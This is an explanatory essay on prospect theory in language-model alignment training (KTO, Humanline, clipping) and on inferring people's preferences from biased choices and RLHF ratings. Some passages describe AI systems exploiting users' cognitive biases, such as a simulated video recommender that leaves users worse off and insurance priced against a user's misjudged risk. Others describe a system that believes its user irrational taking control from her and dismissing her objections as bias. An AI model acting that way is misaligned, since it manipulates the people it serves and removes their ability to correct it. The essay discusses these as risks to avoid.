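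Together, these distortions can have a large effect. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 is worth $60 on average. Someone with the median value function would swap it for a sure $30. If she also weighted both probabilities with a $\gamma$ of 0.61, she would swap it for about $1.

According to Data Colada, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated a pattern that prospect theory predicts. People will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. The explanation is less settled. The economist Oprea argues that complexity affects how people value such gambles, and has defended this view against critics. If the pattern arises because lists of prizes and probabilities are hard to value, there is less reason to expect it when people judge a model's text.

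### KTO: gains and losses without money

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the value function to alignment, the stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. DPO, a common alignment method, learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

The outcome in KTO is a change in probability instead of a sum of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues divide an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before this training began. The outcome $r$ is the logarithm of that ratio, and the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the average $r$ across the model's own answers. The value of an answer is

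$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve. It replaces the original power function, which made training numerically unstable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising $r$ from the reference point to 10 above it increases a good answer's value from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 50 above to 60 above adds less than 0.01.

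KTO did well in the paper's tests. After KTO, a version of the Zephyr model solved 53.5% of the GSM8K school maths problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO on the same data. But KTO leaves out much of prospect theory. It has no probability weighting, because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. By default it has no loss aversion either, since $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1. The table shows the results when Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the weight on good answers and kept the weight on bad ones at 1.

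| Weight on good answers | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The weighting in the top row is closest to human loss aversion, and it did much worse than equal weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, but say the reverse may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to follow several instructions at once, penalizes failures more heavily than it rewards equal successes. How heavily a developer should penalize failure depends on how much harm it does in the task, and we can learn little about that from how people feel about losing money.

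KTO may also succeed for a reason that doesn't involve human psychology. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. An answer labelled good whose $r$ is 50 below the reference point has less than 3% of the influence it would have at that point. Such an answer may simply have the wrong label, and limiting its influence protects the model from noise. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used a curve that stays steep for these answers, the maths score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. They discuss the noise explanation themselves, and the result fits it as well as it fits prospect theory.

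### Does clipping resemble human perception?

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the probability weighting that KTO left out. Alignment training can be offline or online. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed set of answers, usually written by other models. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a program scores them. Online training is slower and less stable but tends to produce better models. Researchers disagree about why, and the paper starts from that question.

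Two popular online methods, PPO and GRPO, limit how much the model learns from each batch of answers. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage $A$, which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the training objective includes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

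where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a recent version. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good answer had a probability of 10%. Once it reaches 12%, raising it further earns nothing until the next batch. The inventors of PPO introduced this clipping to keep training stable.

Liu and colleagues argue that clipping also imitates how people perceive probability. As in KTO, they treat the change in an answer's log probability as a gain or loss. They then assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way as the probabilities of winning money, because measuring the distortion over so many possible answers would be impractical. If $\omega$ is the distribution people perceive and $Q$ is the one training draws on, then

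$$|u(\omega) - u(Q)| \le \|v\|_{\infty}\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)}$$

where $u$ is the utility calculated from each distribution, $\|v\|_{\infty}$ is the largest value an outcome can have, and KL measures how far apart the distributions are. Training on answers drawn roughly as people perceive them would therefore estimate their utility well.

According to the abstract, the paper proves that online sampling comes closer to human perception than offline sampling does. But the inequality shows only that a close match to human perception would be enough. The claim that online sampling provides such a match rests on a diagram and the assumption about money.

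It is also questionable whether a developer should want this match. A model that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time does so at that rate even if its users perceive the risk as 5.5%. In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer raised a similar doubt about an earlier method that built probability weighting into training. The reviewer saw many reasons to question whether a human measure of risk should be the gold standard for fairness.

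To connect weighting to clipping, Liu and colleagues imagine a sampler that rejects some tokens at random so that the rest appear as often as people would expect. It rejects a token if $\rho$ is below a threshold, a constant multiplied by a random draw from a Beta($\gamma$, 1) distribution. They prove that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a special case of a broader version of this sampler.

The proof only weakly connects PPO's clipping to human distortion. With $\gamma$ at 0.61, the random number has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold varies a lot. To get PPO's fixed threshold, the proof lets both parameters of the Beta distribution grow without limit, whereas human distortion corresponds to lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.61. The same proof would work for many other fixed ranges, so it doesn't show that PPO's range is especially human.

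### What Humanline changes

Humanline makes two changes to an existing method such as DPO, KTO or GRPO. The first is to replace the reference model every $k$ steps with a copy of the model in training, on the theory that people's standards move as the model improves. The copy is made just before an update, so the reference is slightly out of date. If it were made after every update, the two models would be identical whenever the loss was calculated, and the second change, clipping, would have no effect.

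The other change clips each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss. Liu and colleagues call this clipping asymmetric because the lower and upper limits can differ. In the main experiments, the limits were 0.22 and 4.48, which are uneven around 1 but symmetric as logarithms (−1.5 and 1.5). Liu and colleagues chose these limits because they worked best, and didn't derive them from a human value of $\gamma$.

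For instruction-following, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the UltraFeedback ArmoRM dataset. The offline answers came from a separate copy of the same model. In the online version, the model answered the same kinds of prompts during training, and the same reward model scored its answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

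| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

With this adjustment, Humanline closed almost the whole gap between offline and online training. The unadjusted results are less consistent. Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online training reached 19.5%. For the larger Gemma 2 27B, trained with DPO, Humanline raised the rate from 45.2% to 61.4%, but online training reached 74.2%. Humanline's answers may be as good as the online ones and shorter, or the adjustment may favour Humanline.

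Humanline also depends on good data. When Gemma 2 27B was trained on answers from the smaller Llama model, Humanline reached an adjusted win rate of 56.3%, well below the 66.5% for online training. It matched online training only with answers from another Gemma model.

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with GRPO. In standard online training, the model generated new answers at every step. In the other runs, it generated 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, so it learned mostly from answers written by an older version of itself. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With Humanline, accuracy on the MATH500 test was 59.3%, the same as with standard online training.

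Sampling 64 times less often still produced the same total number of answers, although Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that it "dramatically reduced computational requirements". The possible saving is in time, because a developer can generate the next answers while the model is still learning from the last ones. Liu and colleagues leave the size of that saving to future work. On the instruction-following task, they found that offline GRPO with Humanline took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO, but twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO. This comparison assumes that the offline answers already exist.

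### Resemblance to people or stabler training?

Several of the paper's results suggest that Humanline's gains come from better optimization. Most of the improvement came from refreshing the reference model, and without that, Humanline did about as badly as ordinary offline training. A moving reference point has some basis in prospect theory, but it is unrelated to overweighting rare outcomes.

Clipping was still necessary to close the gap, but its range mattered little. Five ranges gave DPO win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. When the reference model is one step old, a token's probability has to change more than fourfold in a single update to leave the main range. Clipping therefore presumably affects a few extreme tokens, whereas human weighting distorts nearly every probability. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with random thresholds,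 which is closer to their theory. It did no better than clipping and was less stable.

The mathematics result is hard to explain through human perception, because a program can check the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that clipping and a recent reference model help when a model learns from old answers, whatever the task. The instruction-following results don't measure human perception directly either, because a reward model scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the final ones.

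No independent group seems to have replicated Humanline. Chicago Booth reports that, according to Ethayarajh, the Chinese coding model GLM-5 combined online and Humanline training. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar method. One set of computers generates answers while another trains the model, so the answers come from slightly older versions of it. The developers exclude any token whose probability has changed too much in either direction since the model generated it.

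GLM-5's developers say they use this kind of clipping to prevent instability, and they compare it to an earlier technique called IcePop. They don't cite Humanline or test whether the clipping resembles human perception. GLM-5 is therefore evidence that a large developer finds this kind of clipping useful for stability.

### A biased loss and a biased model

Even if Humanline imitates human perception, the trained model may not have a human bias. A distortion in the training loss affects the model's judgments only if it changes which answer training rewards most.

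Suppose a model forecasts events that happen 1% of the time, and the developer calculates its Brier score by giving each forecast six times as much weight if the event happens. The model then scores best by reporting 0.06/(0.06 + 0.99), or 5.7%, so it will learn to overestimate rare events about as much as people do.

Clipping can slow a change without altering where it ends when the reference model is refreshed during training. Suppose a model gives an unsuitable word a probability of 20%, and further training should reduce this to 1%. Under Humanline's limits, the word stops contributing to the updates once its probability has fallen to about 4.5%. With a fixed reference model, the probability might stay there. Refreshing the reference model sets new limits, which allow the probability to fall to 1%.

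No published study seems to have tested whether Humanline-trained models weight probabilities as people do. Language models generally show less of this distortion than people, although PPO and GRPO are common training methods. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) measured probability weighting at 0.12 in four models, compared with 0.35 in people, and loss aversion ($\lambda$) at 1.12, compared with 2.25 in people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also found weak and inconsistent loss aversion, with $\lambda$ estimates from 0.88 to 1.59.

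This is only weak evidence about clipping, because the models differ in many other ways. The prompt can also have a large effect on loss aversion. When *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters* gave models a loss-averse profile to follow, their average $\lambda$ rose to 3.00. A model can also acquire a human bias without any distortion in the loss. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models pick up the patterns of prospect theory from human language. Developers therefore have to test a model to know whether it has a bias, whatever loss was used to train it.

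### An experiment that could decide

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on the same offline answers, using random thresholds and refreshing the reference model equally often, while varying $\gamma$. One group would use the human value of 0.61, another would use 1, which means no distortion, and a third would use a value above 1, which reverses the distortion. The researchers would adjust the other settings so that every group excluded the same share of tokens and made updates of the same average size. Otherwise, a human-like $\gamma$ might perform better only because it made training gentler.

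Another group would keep the limits on probability ratios but let tokens outside those limits still influence the updates. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one such method, which clips the ratios when calculating how much each answer should count but not when calculating the update itself. If Humanline's benefit comes from blocking updates from extreme tokens, the benefit should be smaller in this group.

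People would then rate the models' answers to everyday requests, and a program would mark the answers to maths problems. If resemblance to people matters, the models trained with a $\gamma$ of 0.61 should get the best ratings, with little or no advantage in maths. Their advantage in ratings should be even larger when $\gamma$ matches the raters' own weighting. That would be much better evidence for Fabi and Hagendorff's proposal to build human biases into models than the Humanline results so far. If stability matters instead, all the values of $\gamma$ should do about equally well on both tasks once the updates are the same size.

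The researchers should also ask each trained model to choose between gambles and forecast rare events. If a model trained with a $\gamma$ of 0.61 still forecast 1% events at about 1%, the distortion in the training method would not have carried over to its forecasts. If it forecast them at 5%, the developer would have to weigh any improvement in its answers against less accurate forecasts.

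## Learning what people want from choices that may be biased

An AI assistant can try to learn what people want from their choices, but those choices also reflect their beliefs and mistakes. Suppose Ruth pays $50 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $4,000. That is $10 more than her expected loss of $40.

She may dislike risk. If a given percentage change in her savings always matters equally to her and she has $10,000, the insurance is worth up to $51 to her. With savings of $100,000, it would be worth only about $41. Or she may overestimate small chances. A modest error would be enough to explain her choice, because the expected loss exceeds the $50 price at any risk above 1.25%. She may also know something the assistant doesn't, such as that her pipes are old and the real risk is 2%. Her expected loss would then be $80, which is $30 more than the insurance costs.

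If Ruth dislikes risk, a helpful assistant should renew the policy and look for the same cover at a lower price. If she overestimates the risk, it should tell her that the risk is 1% and the average loss $40, and let her decide. If she has private knowledge, it should ask what she knows, suggest a plumber, and warn her if the insurer requires her to disclose the problem. But her purchase looks the same in all three cases, so the assistant needs some idea of how Ruth makes mistakes before it can choose a response.

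Economists have the same difficulty with real insurance customers. Cohen and Einav's *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* uses later claims to separate drivers' risk of a claim from their dislike of risk. This works for large groups, since 10,000 people with a 1% risk make about 100 claims a year and 10,000 with a 2% risk make about 200. It hardly helps with one customer such as Ruth, who has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim if her yearly risk is 1%, and an 82% chance if it is 2%.

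*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2012) examined the choices of 4,170 households and found that overweighting small probabilities was an important reason for their caution. The data couldn't show whether households misjudged the risks or knew them and gave them extra weight. The difference matters for an assistant because telling a user the true figure can correct a false belief but may not change how much a known risk bothers them.

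Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, propose a way to separate the two, but it requires choices with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose Ruth could suffer a burglary or a burst pipe, and the burglary would cost her more than the pipe under one policy but less under another. In prospect theory, the extra weight goes to whichever outcome is worst, so it should move from the burglary to the pipe when the policy changes. If she instead overestimates the chance of burglary, the extra weight should stay on the burglary under both policies. Her $50 policy can't reveal the difference because it has only two outcomes, loss or no loss.

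### Why behaviour doesn't settle the question

More data on Ruth's choices wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation. They call this her policy, $\pi$. It results from her reward function $R$, which describes what she wants, and her planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases:

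$$\pi = p(R)$$

The system is given $\pi$ and must infer $p$ and $R$. Many pairs of $p$ and $R$ fit the same $\pi$, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 12. Ruth may be perfectly rational and want exactly the actions she takes, she may want nothing and act from fixed habits, or she may hate everything she does and always choose what she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple theories doesn't rule out these explanations, even though they sound absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that reproduces Ruth's behaviour has to contain a description of that behaviour, and the three absurd ones add almost nothing to it. A sensible explanation probably has to add a lot, such as how strong each of her biases is and why anchoring affects her more when she buys chocolate than when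 she buys wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments for this last claim and state it as a conjecture.

Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both halves of the sensible explanation gives us a woman who wants the opposite of what Ruth wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. She behaves just as Ruth does, and the program that describes her is barely longer.

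Asking Ruth doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour and the system has to assume they are sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. Resource rationality might supply some normative assumptions by predicting which mistakes a mind with limited time and memory should make. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this would work in practice, partly because it would treat what evolution selected for as people's own goals.

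The result rules out inference without assumptions, but people make useful assumptions about each other all the time. We assume that a man who swears as his train pulls away wanted to catch it. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player, Alice, calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win and expect to because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and expect to because he seems confident. We could tell which if we knew how she had estimated her chances. Similarly, it would help to know whether Ruth got her idea of the risk from a plumber or from a frightening news report.

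Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who learn from experience. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers a fifth of its bad meals as good. He will come to expect a good meal 60% of the time, and will make the same choices as an unbiased diner whose restaurant is good 60% of the time. A system that sees where the two diners eat, but not how good their meals are, cannot tell which one is biased.

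Biechy and colleagues show that a system could detect one kind of confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon gives up on the option, while a biased one dismisses the failures. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify people correctly about 95% of the time, if both types were equally common. The researchers say that this test would be far too disruptive for real users, that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that a user who persists may be right. For Ruth, true information would be a better test. If she cancels the policy after seeing good evidence that her own risk is 1%, she had probably overestimated that risk.

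### The danger of learning people's weaknesses

A system that can distinguish Ruth's preferences from her errors could also exploit the errors. If it knows that she treats a 1% chance like a 5% chance, it can charge her nearly $200 for insurance, whereas a system that knows only that she dislikes risk has to offer her insurance that she values.

For this reason, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that AI should learn preferences directly rather than learn biases first and deduce preferences from them. Armstrong's short post about the paper, *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), extends this advice to systems at every level of power and alignment. Learning preferences is risky too, because it helps a system predict what people will do and so manipulate them. A system still in development might gain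 this ability before its goals are right. But Gorman and Armstrong consider knowledge of biases more dangerous, since a system can use it against people without giving them anything in return.

They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, and five concern tricks such as cliff-hangers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the chance that the user watches to the end is

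$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, and doing something else is worth zero. When a system with complete information about the user chose videos to maximize completions, users finished about 77% of them but ended up about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When a system chose the video each user would enjoy most, users finished only 46% but ended up about 3 points better off.

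Most of this harm comes from the system's goal. Every system that maximized completed videos left users worse off, including one that started with no information about them. The system that was initially given only users' preferences did the least harm, but it did more as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. So withholding knowledge of biases delays the harm but doesn't prevent it.

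A system also probably can't learn people's preferences without learning something about their biases. Someone has to tell it that finishing a video because of a cliff-hanger isn't the same as enjoying it, and that is a claim about a bias. Gorman and Armstrong make a good case against giving a detailed model of people's weaknesses to a system that profits from their attention. Their case is weaker for an assistant that is trying to help, because it needs to know something about Ruth's errors to avoid repeating them.

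### What mistakes can reveal

Knowing about errors may even help a system learn preferences faster. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that biased behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does. Suppose someone can have coffee or nothing. A perfectly rational person who likes coffee takes it every time, whether she likes it a little or a lot. A person who makes random errors, but fewer when more is at stake, might take it 73% of the time if she likes it a little and 95% if she likes it a lot. A system that knows she errs this way can estimate how much she likes coffee from how often she takes it.

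Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. A rational planner values each situation $s$ by the best action available:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $P$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count. The researchers created biases by changing one part at a time. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice produces random errors, raising the probabilities of good outcomes produces optimism, and lowering $\gamma$ produces short-sightedness.

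The researchers generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible sets of preferences. A learner that knew a simulated person's exact bias watched up to 30 of her actions and used Bayes' rule to infer her preferences. Every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, at some strength, let the learner infer preferences better than it could from a rational person. The researchers picked the best strength for each type after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse.

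They then simulated drivers merging into traffic. Each driver put one of four weights on keeping to a target speed and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The table gives the learner's log loss for the drivers' true preferences (lower is better) and the equivalent typical probability the learner assigned to those preferences.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true preference |
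|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four possibilities for what a driver wants, 25% is no better than guessing. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, whatever they wanted. The short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, which let the learner narrow the four possibilities down to about two.

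Better inference led to a smaller improvement in driving. Chan and colleagues had a car infer drivers' preferences using a second method, then act on them. On a scale where 100% is the best possible drive and 0% is continuing straight ahead, the car scored 94%, 98% and 86% after watching drivers who planned three, five and seven steps ahead. They started this method's search from the correct preferences, which a real system couldn't do.

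These benefits depend on knowing the bias. A learner that wrongly assumed a biased person was rational apart from random errors could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour. Suppose a person takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner will conclude that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed only random errors. But this doesn't help a system decide whether Ruth has a bias at all.

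People's errors also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods in some cases and shows that no guarantee is possible in others.

### Raters who may be biased

Developers infer preferences on a large scale when they train chatbots on ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is

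$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\beta$ is the rater's assumed reliability. If the first answer is better by two points, a rater with a $\beta$ of 1 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.1 only 55% of the time.

Developers normally use one value of $\beta$ for every rating. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model judge how likely each rating was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered $\beta$ for those that probably did. They tested this on Malberg and colleagues' bias tests, using simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed $\beta$. The drop to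 about 1.7% isn't surprising, because a reward model trained on such ratings will score the biased answer higher almost every time.

"Correct" here means that the model's output matched the answer key. But Malberg and colleagues' key labels some sensible answers as biased, as in the question about cleaning products. If the judge's verdicts matched that key, Horter and colleagues' method would give less weight to raters who preferred those answers. If the verdicts consistently differed from the key, the method could override them, because the researchers checked the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where they were systematically wrong according to the key.

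Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Much of the dispute about biases is over what those experiments show, so the reply doesn't justify trusting every item in the key.

Real raters have other tendencies that are hard to classify. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to favour more typical text even among equally correct answers, and a reward model that fits their ratings perfectly can preserve this tendency. Raters may find familiar wording easier to read, which is a preference worth respecting, or they may mistake familiarity for quality. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that incomplete or inaccurate information can also sway people's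 decisions. A rater who prefers a wrong medical answer because she believes it is right presumably wants a correct one.

Some distortions are easier to identify because developers can detect them without knowing which response is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing how raters' working conditions affect their ratings, an effect it presents as plausible and testable. If raters reverse their verdicts on the same pairs at the end of a long shift, the developer has good reason to discount the late ratings.

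### Predicting people, advising them and acting for them

A system that only has to predict people should keep their biases. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people who weren't in the training data, Centaur typically gave their actual choices a probability of about 64% (a log loss of 0.44), compared with 57% (0.56) for specialized psychological models and 56% (0.58) for the original Llama.

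In one test, Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour, predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. People in the original study were also better at predicting other people than the artificial player. Training Centaur away from human biases would make it worse at predicting what people do.

Critics dispute what Centaur explains. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it proposes no mechanism of thought and so can't lead to a unified theory of cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about it. For an assistant, the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann identified is more important. Even a perfect Centaur would model only Ruth's policy, so we could use it to predict that she will buy the insurance, but we couldn't infer from it whether she should.

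*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) similarly distinguishes forward models, which predict what people will do given their preferences, from inverse models, which infer what they want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have wanted to infer rewards both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that act well. The harm from a mistaken inference about Ruth's preferences depends heavily on how a system uses that inference.

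Suppose that Ruth's pipes are old and her risk really is 2%, but the system classifies her as having an exaggerated fear of small risks. If it only makes predictions, it may predict that she will cancel the policy when she hears that the average risk is 1%. She doesn't cancel, and the failed prediction gives the developer a reason to correct the system.

If the system advises Ruth, the harm depends on what it tells her. She may cancel if it calls her fear irrational and she trusts it. But if it tells her that the average risk is 1% and asks whether hers might be higher, she can mention the pipes.

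If the system manages her insurance and cancels the policy, she saves $50 but takes on an expected loss of $80, so she is $30 worse off on average. She may not find out until a pipe bursts. If she had really been overestimating a 1% risk, cancelling would have saved her $10 on average. Even ignoring any dislike of risk, the system should cancel without asking only if it is more than 75% sure that she is mistaken. Since it can easily ask her, it should hardly ever cancel without doing so.

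The opposite error is to treat a real mistake as a preference. This has little effect on predictions of what Ruth will buy next, but an adviser that makes this error won't tell her the true risk. A system that buys things for her may conclude that she likes paying 25% more than her expected loss, and buy her overpriced insurance for her phone and luggage too.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but believes she is irrational has a reason to take control away from her. If it also dismisses her objections as more evidence of bias, she has no way to correct it. An assistant that acts for Ruth should therefore let her reverse its decisions even when it thinks she is wrong.
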